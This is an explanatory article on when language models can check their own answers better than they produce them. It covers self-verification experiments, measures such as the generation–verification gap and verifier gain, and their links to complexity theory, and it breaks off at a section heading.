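# When language models can check an answer more easily than they can produce one

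## What does it mean for a model to check its own answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. People use it to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, but its answers are often wrong. An easy way to try to catch mistakes is to give the model its own answer and ask whether it is right. Researchers call this self-verification when the model only judges the answer, and self-correction when it also rewrites it. People use both methods in the hope that a model can recognize a right answer more reliably than it can produce one, which is true only for some tasks and models.

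A model that checks its own answer acts as both generator and verifier. As the generator, it produces an answer to a question. As the verifier, it receives the question with an answer and judges whether the answer is right. The model is the same in both roles, and only the prompt, the text it receives, changes. A second model or an ordinary program can also act as the verifier. Some programs are sound verifiers, which means they never accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. One example is a few lines of code that check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules.

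### Five answers to one problem

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers rather than storing one answer to each question, and each run samples one answer from that distribution. Two samples for the same question will often differ, and one may be right and the other wrong. A setting called the temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer is the same, or nearly the same, every time.

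*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the next step with a school arithmetic problem. Weng earns 12 dollars an hour babysitting and worked for 50 minutes, so she earned 10 dollars. Suppose a model answers the question five times, then judges each answer separately.

| Working | Answer (dollars) | Actually | Model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes is 0.833 hours, times 12 | 10 | right | correct |
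| 50 minutes is 5/6 of an hour, times 12 | 10 | right | correct |
| 50 minutes is 0.5 hours, times 12 | 6 | wrong | incorrect |
| 0.20 dollars a minute, times 50 | 10 | right | incorrect |
| 50 minutes is 0.5 hours, times 12, plus a bonus of 2 | 8 | wrong | correct |

Three of the five answers are right, an accuracy of 60%. If we discard the two that the model rejected, two of the remaining three are right, so the accuracy rises to 66.7% without any outside information.

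The verifier accepted the wrong answer with the invented bonus, a false positive, and rejected the right answer that worked by the minute, a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here one in two, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, here one in three. Filtering helped despite these errors because the verifier was more likely to accept a right answer (two in three) than a wrong one (one in two). If the chances had been equal, as with a verifier that accepts everything or decides by coin toss, the expected accuracy would have stayed at 60%.

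The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a verifier's usefulness. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier that approves every answer is also right 95% of the time, but it filters out none of the wrong answers.

Rejection sampling means drawing answers and keeping only those the verifier accepts. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question and then filtered them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, instead drew one answer at a time until the verifier accepted one, and kept the tenth if it had rejected all ten. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of this procedure approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, its false negatives only increase the number of attempts needed. False positives are more harmful, especially on hard questions. If a generator is right once in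 a hundred tries, and the verifier accepts every right answer and only 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about five wrong answers for each right one.

### Ways of asking for a judgment

The quickest method reads the judgment off the model's own probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and recorded the probability that the model gave to (A). Song and colleagues do much the same with the words "Correct" and "Incorrect":

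score = P("Correct") / (P("Correct") + P("Incorrect"))

The score is a number between 0 and 1, so the experimenter has to choose a cut-off. The cut-off can be a fixed value, such as 0.8, or a rule that keeps the top-scoring share of answers to each question.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a model has more trouble judging its own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because its own answers lie close to the border of what it treats as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability the model gave to "True" was usually near 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them helped, though less when the answers were long.

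A second method is to prompt the model to write a short justification, called a chain of thought, before it gives a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the justification could be up to 50 words long, and an answer was kept only if it met a threshold score of 8 or 9. Scores clustered near the top of the scale, and 10 was the most common score for every model whose scores they plotted.

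In a tournament, the model compares two answers to the same problem and picks the better one. The winner goes on to the next round, so five rounds reduce 32 answers to one. Because the judgment is only relative, a wrong answer wins if all 32 are wrong. The order of the answers had a mild effect, with the model preferring the first one 56% of the time on average.

How much self-checking helps depends on the method. Qwen-1.5 14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solved 63.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. Filtering its answers by written verdict raised this by 1.8 points, and a five-round tournament raised it by 3.2. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" had effects ranging from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 5.6, depending on the cut-off. A finding that a model cannot check its own work therefore applies only to the method of checking that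 was tested.

### What has to hold for checking to help

Song and colleagues set out three conditions for a benefit. The first is that the samples must differ in quality. If a model always gives the same answer, or only wrong ones, there is no better answer to select. Training can reduce this variety. For this reason, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, stopped training their generator after two passes through the data. With more passes, its single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples was right soon fell.

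The model's judgments must also accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Very small models tend to fail this requirement. The half-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 solved 11% of GSM8K, and filtering its answers by its own written verdicts did not change that figure.

Finally, the procedure must act on the judgments. A filter does this automatically. Song and colleagues also considered training a new model on the accepted answers, in which case the new model must reproduce their quality. Self-correction is harder because the model must keep its right answers and replace its wrong ones with better ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. It reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggests that a stronger model's remaining errors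 are deeper and so harder to correct, though three models are too few to settle that.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models play Codenames, a game in which a one-word clue must lead a partner to certain target words. When given a chance to revise, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns rather than selectively, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

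### How the belief arose, and who doubted it

The idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one got early support from work on school mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built GSM8K because the language models of 2021 kept failing at multi-step problems, where one mistake ruins the rest of the solution. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. For each new problem, the verifier ranked 100 solutions and the system returned the top-ranked one. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger would have, and they credited the gain partly to verification "being a simpler task than generation in general". But training the verifier required known correct answers. Results also got worse when it had more than 400 solutions to rank,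 apparently because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models rate their own answers, without a specially trained verifier. Answers that the largest model rated more likely true than false were right far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Scores improved by an average of about 20 points across seven tasks, with most of the gain coming from tasks such as dialogue, where quality is a matter of preference. In math, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The gain was small because the feedback rarely identified errors. For 94% of the math answers, ChatGPT commented that everything looked good. When an outside source revealed which answers were wrong,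 the gain exceeded 5 points.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) stored a model's written reflections on its failures and supplied them at the next attempt. They reported a gain of 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. Here too the model had outside help, because after each attempt a program compared its answer with the reference answer and reported success or failure.

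Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed such help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In what they called intrinsic self-correction, the model reviews its answer and answers again without outside feedback. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With an answer key |
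|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The answer key's only role was to stop the process once an answer was right. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K than wrong answers to right ones. The sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA is probably partly due to the request to check, which encourages a model to switch to another of the listed options. Huang and colleagues tried several wordings of the request on two other models, and none improved accuracy.

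They also raised two objections to earlier successes that any later claim has to answer. First, reviewing takes extra computation, so it should be compared with other ways of using that computation. On GSM8K, a majority vote among nine answers reached 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the model that used as many responses reached 83.0%. Second, some of the initial prompts had been poor. In one writing task, a better initial prompt scored 81.8% without review, and adding review lowered the score to 75.1%.

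Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, questioned the belief that models can check answers more easily than they can produce them. They traced it to computational complexity theory, in which many problems have solutions that are quick to check but apparently slow to find. They doubted that this matters to a system that may work largely by approximate recall. When GPT-4 criticized its own answers to number puzzles, graph colorings and plans, performance fell in almost every domain. A main cause was false negatives, in which the model rejected correct answers. Replacing GPT-4's self-criticism with a sound verifier brought large gains. Most of these gains remained when the model received no criticism and simply tried again, so the benefit came mainly from the verifier's reliable verdicts.

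These results come from older models, and the unqualified 2023 claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the chains of thought of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that self-correction methods improve results, especially on complex reasoning, but help little with reasoning models, which are already trained to reason at length before answering.

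The gains also depend heavily on the task. Stav and colleagues asked five recent models to find true-or-false values that satisfy logical formulas. After one unaided review, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on the formulas, but fell from 35.0% to 34.5% on the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark. The study did not compare review with a second independent attempt, so the objection about computation still applies. But on the formulas, review turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases for any model, which is hard to explain unless the models were checking their answers.

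Researchers now disagree about which tasks models can check their own answers on, rather than whether they can do so at all. Most of the evidence concerns four kinds of task: puzzles such as Sudoku and graph coloring, planning, mathematics, and recalling facts.

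## How is the gap between producing and checking measured?

The simplest measure is the rise in accuracy after filtering, which in the babysitting example is 6.7 percentage points, from 60% to 66.7%. Song and colleagues call this rise the generation–verification gap. Other researchers compare a model's producing and checking in different ways, and one of their measures has the same name. One measure can show that checking helps when another shows that it doesn't.

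### The gap and the relative gap

A verifier changes how much each answer counts. In rejection sampling, an accepted answer gets a weight of 1 and a rejected answer a weight of 0. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one, gives a new distribution over answers to the question. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two distributions:

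gap = accuracy after reweighting − accuracy before

Song and colleagues calculate this for each question and then average over the questions, so every question counts equally, even if the verifier accepted nearly all the answers to one and hardly any to another.

The weights need not be 0 and 1. In one common form of reinforcement learning, an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. Whatever the weights, a line of algebra gives the gap on a single question as

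gap = covariance of weight and correctness / average weight

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, 60% of the answers were right, the verifier accepted 60%, and 40% were both right and accepted. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.04, and dividing it by the average weight of 0.6 gives 0.067, or 6.7 points. The gap on a question is positive exactly when right answers have a higher average weight than wrong ones.

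For a generator that is right 99% of the time, the gap cannot exceed one point, and the few remaining errors are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the rise by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

In the example, the room left was 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or 16.7%. A sound verifier has a relative gap of 100% on any question that the generator gets right only some of the time. A verifier that lowers accuracy has a negative relative gap, which can fall far below −100% if the generator was already right nearly every time.

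Song and colleagues compute this ratio for each question and then average the results, so the relative gap can differ from the average gap divided by the average room for improvement. On GSM8K, Qwen-2 72B was right 81.7% of the time, and its accuracy rose 2.45 points when it kept only answers it had scored at least 9 out of 10. Dividing 2.45 by the remaining 18.3 points gives 13%, but the relative gap was 19.9%. The much smaller Qwen-2 1.5B gained slightly more, 2.80 points, but its relative gap was only 10.1% because it had far more room for improvement.

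The two measures can have opposite signs. With the same cut-off, Qwen-1.5 7B had a gap of +0.70 points and a relative gap of −0.35%. This can happen if, for example, filtering raises accuracy from 10% to 40% on one question and lowers it from 90% to 80% on another. The average gap is then +10 points, but the relative gaps are +33% and −100%, which average −33%. The relative gap is most sensitive to questions that the model nearly always gets right, because a small loss of accuracy there is large compared with the room left for improvement. If the model always gets a question right, there is no room for improvement and the relative gap is undefined.

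### How Song and colleagues took their measurements

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. They avoided models with further training because that training differs between models and may already include rounds of self-checking, as it did for Llama 3.1. The prompts for answering and for judging each contained four worked examples. Responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and could not exceed 512 tokens. An answer counted as right if its final result matched the reference, regardless of its working.

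With 128 answers to each question, the estimate of a model's accuracy on a single question has a standard error of at most about 4.4 percentage points. These errors largely cancel out over the 1,320 questions of GSM8K or the 5,000 of MATH, a set of competition problems.

Song and colleagues had the verifier judge each answer only once to save computation. To check whether one judgment was enough, they had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answers 64 times each. The larger models gave most answers nearly the same verdict every time, so a single judgment was usually representative, though less so for the smaller models.

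Repeating the judgment does not remove errors that the judgments share. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) used eight language models to judge answers to 500 MATH problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. When a majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen model, replaced a single such call, the average share of accepted answers that were right stayed at about 72%, and the share fell on 61% of the problems.

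Two choices in the set-up affect how broadly the results apply. Song and colleagues reported each method at the cut-offs that had worked best, which probably makes the verifier look a little better than it is. Their limit of 512 tokens also leaves no space for the long reasoning of recent models, whereas Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on the answers themselves, rather than by training a new model on the accepted answers and comparing it with the old one, because training can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to checking. When they trained Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B this way, accuracy rose by more than the gap. The extra gain came from the new models learning to state the final answer in the format the marking program expected.

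### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues wanted to predict the benefit of resampling without doing it. Their measure, verifier gain, is the verifier's precision (the share of the answers it accepts that are right) minus the generator's accuracy.

Let p be the generator's accuracy. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, which is one minus the false negative rate. Let FPR be the false positive rate. Of all the answers, a share p·TPR is right and accepted, and a share (1−p)·FPR is wrong and accepted. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

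precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

Subtracting p and simplifying gives

gain = p(1−p)(TPR − FPR) / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

The denominator is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, so it is positive unless the verifier rejects everything. If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, p(1−p) is positive too. The gain then has the same sign as TPR − FPR, so filtering helps exactly when the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. In the babysitting example, p is 0.6, TPR is 2/3 and FPR is 1/2, so the gain is 6.7 points. With yes-or-no verdicts on a single question, verifier gain equals Song and colleagues' gap.

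The formula is easier to use with odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR. If one answer in ten is right, the odds are 1 to 9. A verifier that accepts right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones raises the odds to 2 to 9, a precision of 18%. The table applies verifiers with ratios of 2 and 20 to generators of different accuracy.

| Generator accuracy | Gain, ratio 2 | Relative gap, ratio 2 | Gain, ratio 20 | Relative gap, ratio 20 |
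|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 points | 9% | 59.0 points | 66% |
| 50% | 16.7 points | 33% | 45.2 points | 90% |
| 90% | 4.7 points | 47% | 9.4 points | 94% |

The same verifier can look strong or weak when the gap is measured in points, depending on the generator. Its relative gap rises with the generator's accuracy, even if the verifier stays the same. So when the relative gap grows with pretraining compute, as Song and colleagues found, part of the growth may come from better answers rather than better judgment. However, a better generator's errors are usually harder to detect, so a verifier has to improve just to keep its ratio constant.

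Verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts, but real systems stop earlier. Suppose the system allows k attempts and keeps the last answer if the verifier has rejected them all. If the verifier accepts a share a of the answers to a question, the expected improvement on that question is

gain × (1 − (1−a)^(k−1))

When the verifier accepts 60% of answers (*a* = 60%), as in the babysitting example, three attempts deliver 84% of the full gain. When it accepts only 5%, three attempts deliver 10% of the gain and ten deliver 37%.

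To test whether verifier gain predicts real results, Lu and colleagues ran resampling with all 144 pairings of 12 models as generator and verifier. The overall trends in the measured improvements closely followed the predictions. The measurements were noisy where the predicted gain was small, and gains were smallest in the 12 pairings where a model checked its own answers. The experiment therefore supports using verifier gain to rank pairs of models, but it is weaker evidence that self-verification will produce a predicted gain of, say, two points.

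### What pooling over questions hides

The formulas above are exact for one question. Lu and colleagues compute precision over a whole dataset, pooling the accepted answers to all its questions. Pooled precision can show a gain even when resampling produces none.

Suppose a verifier checks 100 answers to each of two questions. On the easy question, 90 answers are right, and the verifier accepts all 100. On the hard question, 10 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 20% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

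| | Right answers | Accepted answers | Accepted and right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90 of 100 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Hard question | 10 of 100 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Both pooled | 100 of 200 | 120 | 92 | 76.7% |

The pooled accuracy is 50% and the pooled precision is 76.7%, an apparent gain of 26.7 points. The pooled acceptance rates also look good, at 92% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones. But resampling has to return an answer to each question, and its answers are still right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% of the time on the hard one, so the average stays at 50%.

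This verifier can recognize an easy question but cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. A system that may decline to answer could still use the verifier by drawing one answer per question and withholding those it rejects. The system would answer 60% of the questions and get 76.7% of those right. Pooled precision is the correct measure for such a system, but not for one that must answer every question.

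Pooled precision can also understate how much a verifier helps. Suppose the verifier accepts half of the right answers and no wrong ones on the easy question, and all of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones on the hard question. Pooled precision is then 43%, below the accuracy of 50%. Yet resampling raises accuracy to 100% on the easy question and 12% on the hard one, for an average of 56%.

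Real verifiers vary in this way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that verifiers accept right answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a language model judging repairs to real software faults from SWE-bench was more lenient on easy faults. Forecasts of the final success rate were off by 5.35 points when they used acceptance rates pooled across faults, and by 2.74 points when they used a separate rate for each fault.

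The remedy is to draw several answers to each question, compute the gain within each question, and then average across questions, as Song and colleagues' definition requires. This means generating and judging more answers. Lu and colleagues recommend verifier gain partly because it can be estimated from a single round of judging, but one answer per question isn't enough to show whether the verifier can tell right answers from wrong ones or only easy questions from hard ones. Their resampling experiment doesn't rule out this problem either, because the predictions could all be too high by a similar amount and still rank the pairs correctly.

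### Why two accuracies cannot be set side by side

The most direct measure would compare the share of questions a model answers correctly with the share of answers it judges correctly. If a model solves 40% of problems and judges 65% of answers correctly, checking seems easier than producing.

One difficulty is guessing. A coin toss gives the right verdict half the time, whereas a random guess at an open question is almost never right. The usual correction rescales a score so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect result as one:

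corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If half the answers to be judged are right, random guessing scores 50%, and correcting for chance reduces a checking score of 65% to 30%. A model that produces correct answers 40% of the time then goes from seeming 25 points better at checking to 10 points worse. The correction is crude because it assumes that a model either knows the verdict or guesses blindly, but without it the model gets credit for lucky guesses.

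The other difficulty is the base rate, the share of the judged answers that are in fact right. A verifier that accepts everything only matches the generator's accuracy, and one that rejects everything scores one minus that figure. In general, with p, TPR and FPR as before,

verification accuracy − p = (1−p)(1−FPR) − p(1−TPR)

The first term on the right is the share of all answers that are wrong and rejected, and the second is the share that are right and rejected. Verification accuracy therefore exceeds generation accuracy when the verifier rejects more wrong answers than right ones. This condition is different from TPR > FPR, and two invented verifiers show how much the two conditions can differ.

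| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator accuracy | 95% | 10% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Verification accuracy | 89% | 82% |
| Precision | 98.3% | 10% |
| Gain from filtering | 3.3 points | none |

Verifier A is less accurate than its generator, yet filtering with it cuts the error rate among the remaining answers by about two-thirds. Verifier B is 72 points more accurate than its generator, but only because it rejects nine in ten answers and most answers are wrong. It is useless as a filter because it rejects answers at random.

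*Hard2Verify* (2025) asked three leading models to judge the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematical problems. Human annotators had already marked these steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps the models judged correctly was higher than the share they had got right. This result is most informative on problems where most steps were right, because a verifier that approved every step would only have matched the share that were right. A verifier that rejected every step would have exceeded that share on any problem where most steps were wrong.

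*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports the opposite pattern. Across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving, and they accepted right solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. Checking may still have been useful, as it is with Verifier A, which has the same profile. Whether filtering would have helped depends on how often the models accepted right solutions and how often they accepted wrong ones, and overall accuracy combines these two rates into one number.

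Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, account for the base rate by subtracting the score from always saying "right" or always saying "wrong", whichever is higher. If one candidate answer in ten is wrong, always saying "right" scores 90%, so only accuracy above 90% counts. This measures how much a verdict helps someone who wants to know whether a statement is true. It can still undervalue a verifier used as a filter. Verifier A, for example, scores 89%, below the 95% it would get by always saying "right".

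The experiments avoid this problem by showing the model equal numbers of right and wrong candidates. The resulting score, balanced accuracy, is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. It exceeds 50% exactly when TPR exceeds FPR, which is also the condition for a positive gain. Verifier A scores 80% and Verifier B scores 50%.

Balanced accuracy still depends on where the wrong candidates come from. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can rule out "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London". Wrong answers that a researcher invents may be easier to reject than the model's own mistakes, which were plausible enough for the model to produce. High balanced accuracy on invented errors is therefore weak evidence that the model can filter its own answers.

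### Right answers that the verifier misses

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the generation–verification gap as pass@k minus the accuracy of the answers that the verifier selects. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. It is the highest accuracy that any selection could achieve, because a perfect verifier would pick a right answer whenever there is one.

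Song and colleagues use the same name, but with nearly the opposite meaning. Their gap is large when the verifier adds a lot, while Saad-Falcon and colleagues' gap is large when the verifier misses a lot, and they aim to shrink it.

Their results show how the two measures are related. They drew 100 answers to each question from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and compared several ways of selecting one. Their system, Weaver, combines the votes of up to 33 other models and estimates how reliable each is, mainly from the pattern of agreement among them. The figures are percentage accuracies on 500 MATH problems and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

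| | First answer | Self-verification | Majority vote | Weaver | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 83.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9 | 43.1 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 |

On GPQA Diamond, a sound verifier could have added 38.1 points to the first answer's score. Self-verification added 0.2 and missed 37.9, while Weaver added 29.2 and missed 8.9. What a verifier adds corresponds roughly to the gap of Song and colleagues, and what it misses is the gap of Saad-Falcon and colleagues. The two always sum to the same total, but either one alone doesn't show what share of that total the verifier captured. Majority vote, which involves no checking, beat self-verification on both tests.

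The missed part also has a weakness, because pass@k always rises with k. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, 100 answers have a 63% chance of including a right one. Drawing more answers can therefore widen the gap even if the verifier is no worse, so two gaps are comparable only at the same k.

Multiple-choice questions make this problem worse because blind guessing among four options produces at least one right answer in ten tries 94% of the time. Pass@k counts these lucky guesses as correct answers the verifier should have found, even though the generator had no better basis for them than for its wrong answers. The 81.0% on GPQA Diamond may therefore overstate what the model could produce by reasoning.

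### Agreement between a model's two roles

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often a model's answers agree with its own checks of them. The share of its own answers that a model endorses is a flawed measure of this consistency, because a model that approves everything would get a perfect score.

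They closed this loophole in two ways. For some tasks, they asked the model at random for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, then asked it to judge whether the answer was right. The model was consistent if it approved an answer it had meant to be right or rejected one it had meant to be wrong. For other tasks, they gave the verifier two options in random order, one of which was the generator's intended answer. A model that approves everything or always chooses the first option now scores about 50%.

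On average, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 79.1%, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, 59.9%. Consistency varied widely between tasks. For GPT-4, it was 95.3% on trivia questions and 62.0% on puzzles that required changing one number in a sum to reach a given total.

A model can be consistent without being correct as either generator or verifier. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when asked for a correct answer. If it then accepts every answer it gave when asked for a correct one, and rejects every answer it gave when asked for a wrong one, its consistency is 100%. But it has accepted all of its unintended mistakes, so filtering gains nothing. Now pair the same generator with a verifier that makes no errors. This verifier rejects the 40% of attempted correct answers that are wrong. If half the prompts ask for a wrong answer, and the model always succeeds in producing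 one, consistency falls to 80%. The better verifier scores lower because a verifier can improve on a generator only by sometimes disagreeing with it.

The measure is still useful for finding contradictions such as the one about 7 + 8, where one of the two roles must be wrong. Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-30B on its own answers and verdicts, keeping only those that agreed and using no reference answers. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and over six tasks the quality of its answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of its verdicts by 6.3%. So disagreement in that model was often a sign of error in one role or the other, though it did not show which role was wrong.

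### What each measure can answer

| Measure | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Generation–verification gap (Song and colleagues) | How many points does filtering or reweighting add, averaged over questions? | It is small for accurate generators, however good the verifier |
| Relative gap | What share of the room for improvement does the verifier recover? | It rises with generator accuracy even if the verifier stays the same, and a few easy questions can dominate it |
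| Verifier gain | How much would unlimited resampling add? | When pooled over questions, it credits a verifier for telling easy questions from hard ones |
| Verification accuracy | How often is the verdict correct? | A constant verdict can score high, and a useful filter can score below the generator |
| Balanced accuracy | Does the verifier accept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones? | It depends on how hard the wrong candidates are to reject, and can suffer from pooling |
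| Pass@k minus selected accuracy | How many right answers among the samples does the verifier miss? | It can grow with the number of samples and counts lucky guesses as missed answers |
| Generator–validator consistency | Do the model's two roles agree? | A model that endorses all its honest mistakes can score 100% |

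## What does computational complexity say about checking?

The usual argument that checking should be easier than producing comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Lu and colleagues use it to explain why they found larger verifier gains on Sudoku and logical formulas than on matrix multiplication. They argue that Sudoku and formulas are slow to solve but quick to check, while a matrix product is no quicker to check than to compute. Results from late 2026 have made part of this explanation outdated, another part was wrong from the start, and some researchers doubt that complexity is relevant to language models at all.

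### Satisfiability, P and NP

The standard example is 3SAT, short for 3-satisfiability. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to choose values for the variables that make every clause true. The table shows a formula with four clauses and two attempts to satisfy it.

| Clause | x and z true, y and w false | x and y true, z and w false |
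|---|---|---|
| x or y or z | true | true |
| not x or not y or w | true | **false** |
| not x or z or w | true | **false** |
| y or not z or not w | true | true |

The first assignment satisfies the formula and the second does not. Checking an assignment takes one pass down the list, and a single false clause rules it out. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, that takes at most 1,200 look-ups. Finding a satisfying assignment can take far longer, because the number of possible assignments grows from 16 with four variables to about 10^30 with 100. Good programs rule out many assignments at once and solve many large formulas in practice, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula.

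A method counts as fast here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on a problem of size n grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of information that lets a program confirm the answer in polynomial time. For 3SAT, the question is whether the formula can be satisfied, and any satisfying assignment is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve the problem in polynomial time doesn't need the certificate.

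A fast way to answer the yes-or-no question would also give a fast way to find the assignment. The first question is whether the formula can be satisfied at all. If it can, the next question is whether it can still be satisfied with x fixed as true. If so, x stays true, and otherwise it is set to false. Repeating this second step for each of the n variables, with earlier values kept fixed, gives a satisfying assignment after at most n + 1 questions. 3SAT is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

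### A conjecture about large problems

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The question was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column. If P equaled NP, finding a satisfying assignment would also take only polynomial time.

A closely related question was settled in November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that two classes called VP and VNP differ. These classes concern computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. The proofs show that the permanent of a large matrix cannot be computed this way in a polynomial number of steps. (The permanent of the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Its determinant uses a minus sign instead of the plus, and can be computed quickly at any size.) The theorist Lance Fortnow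 explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, why this doesn't settle P versus NP. Ordinary programs can use other operations too, so they might easily solve problems that are hard with addition and multiplication alone. He thinks P versus NP is still far from being solved.

Lu and colleagues state that Sudoku and 3SAT "require exponential solving time." This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP, and for 3SAT it is false. It resembles the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that, for some fixed c above zero, every method for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow gave the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn however small c is. Anthropic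 followed with a second proof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P and NP may well differ.

None of this makes an actual puzzle easier to solve. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

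A puzzle's membership in NP does not show that small versions of it are easier to check than to solve. P and NP describe how the worst-case work grows as problems get larger. A 9-by-9 Sudoku has a fixed size, so there are finitely many such puzzles, and a program could in principle store all the solutions and look one up as quickly as it could check one. Even without stored solutions, an ordinary computer solves a newspaper Sudoku in a fraction of a second. If checking helps a language model on puzzles of this size, the explanation has to come from the number and kind of steps the model would need to solve a puzzle and to check a solution, which membership in NP does not determine.

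### Checking a coloring, and checking that it is the best

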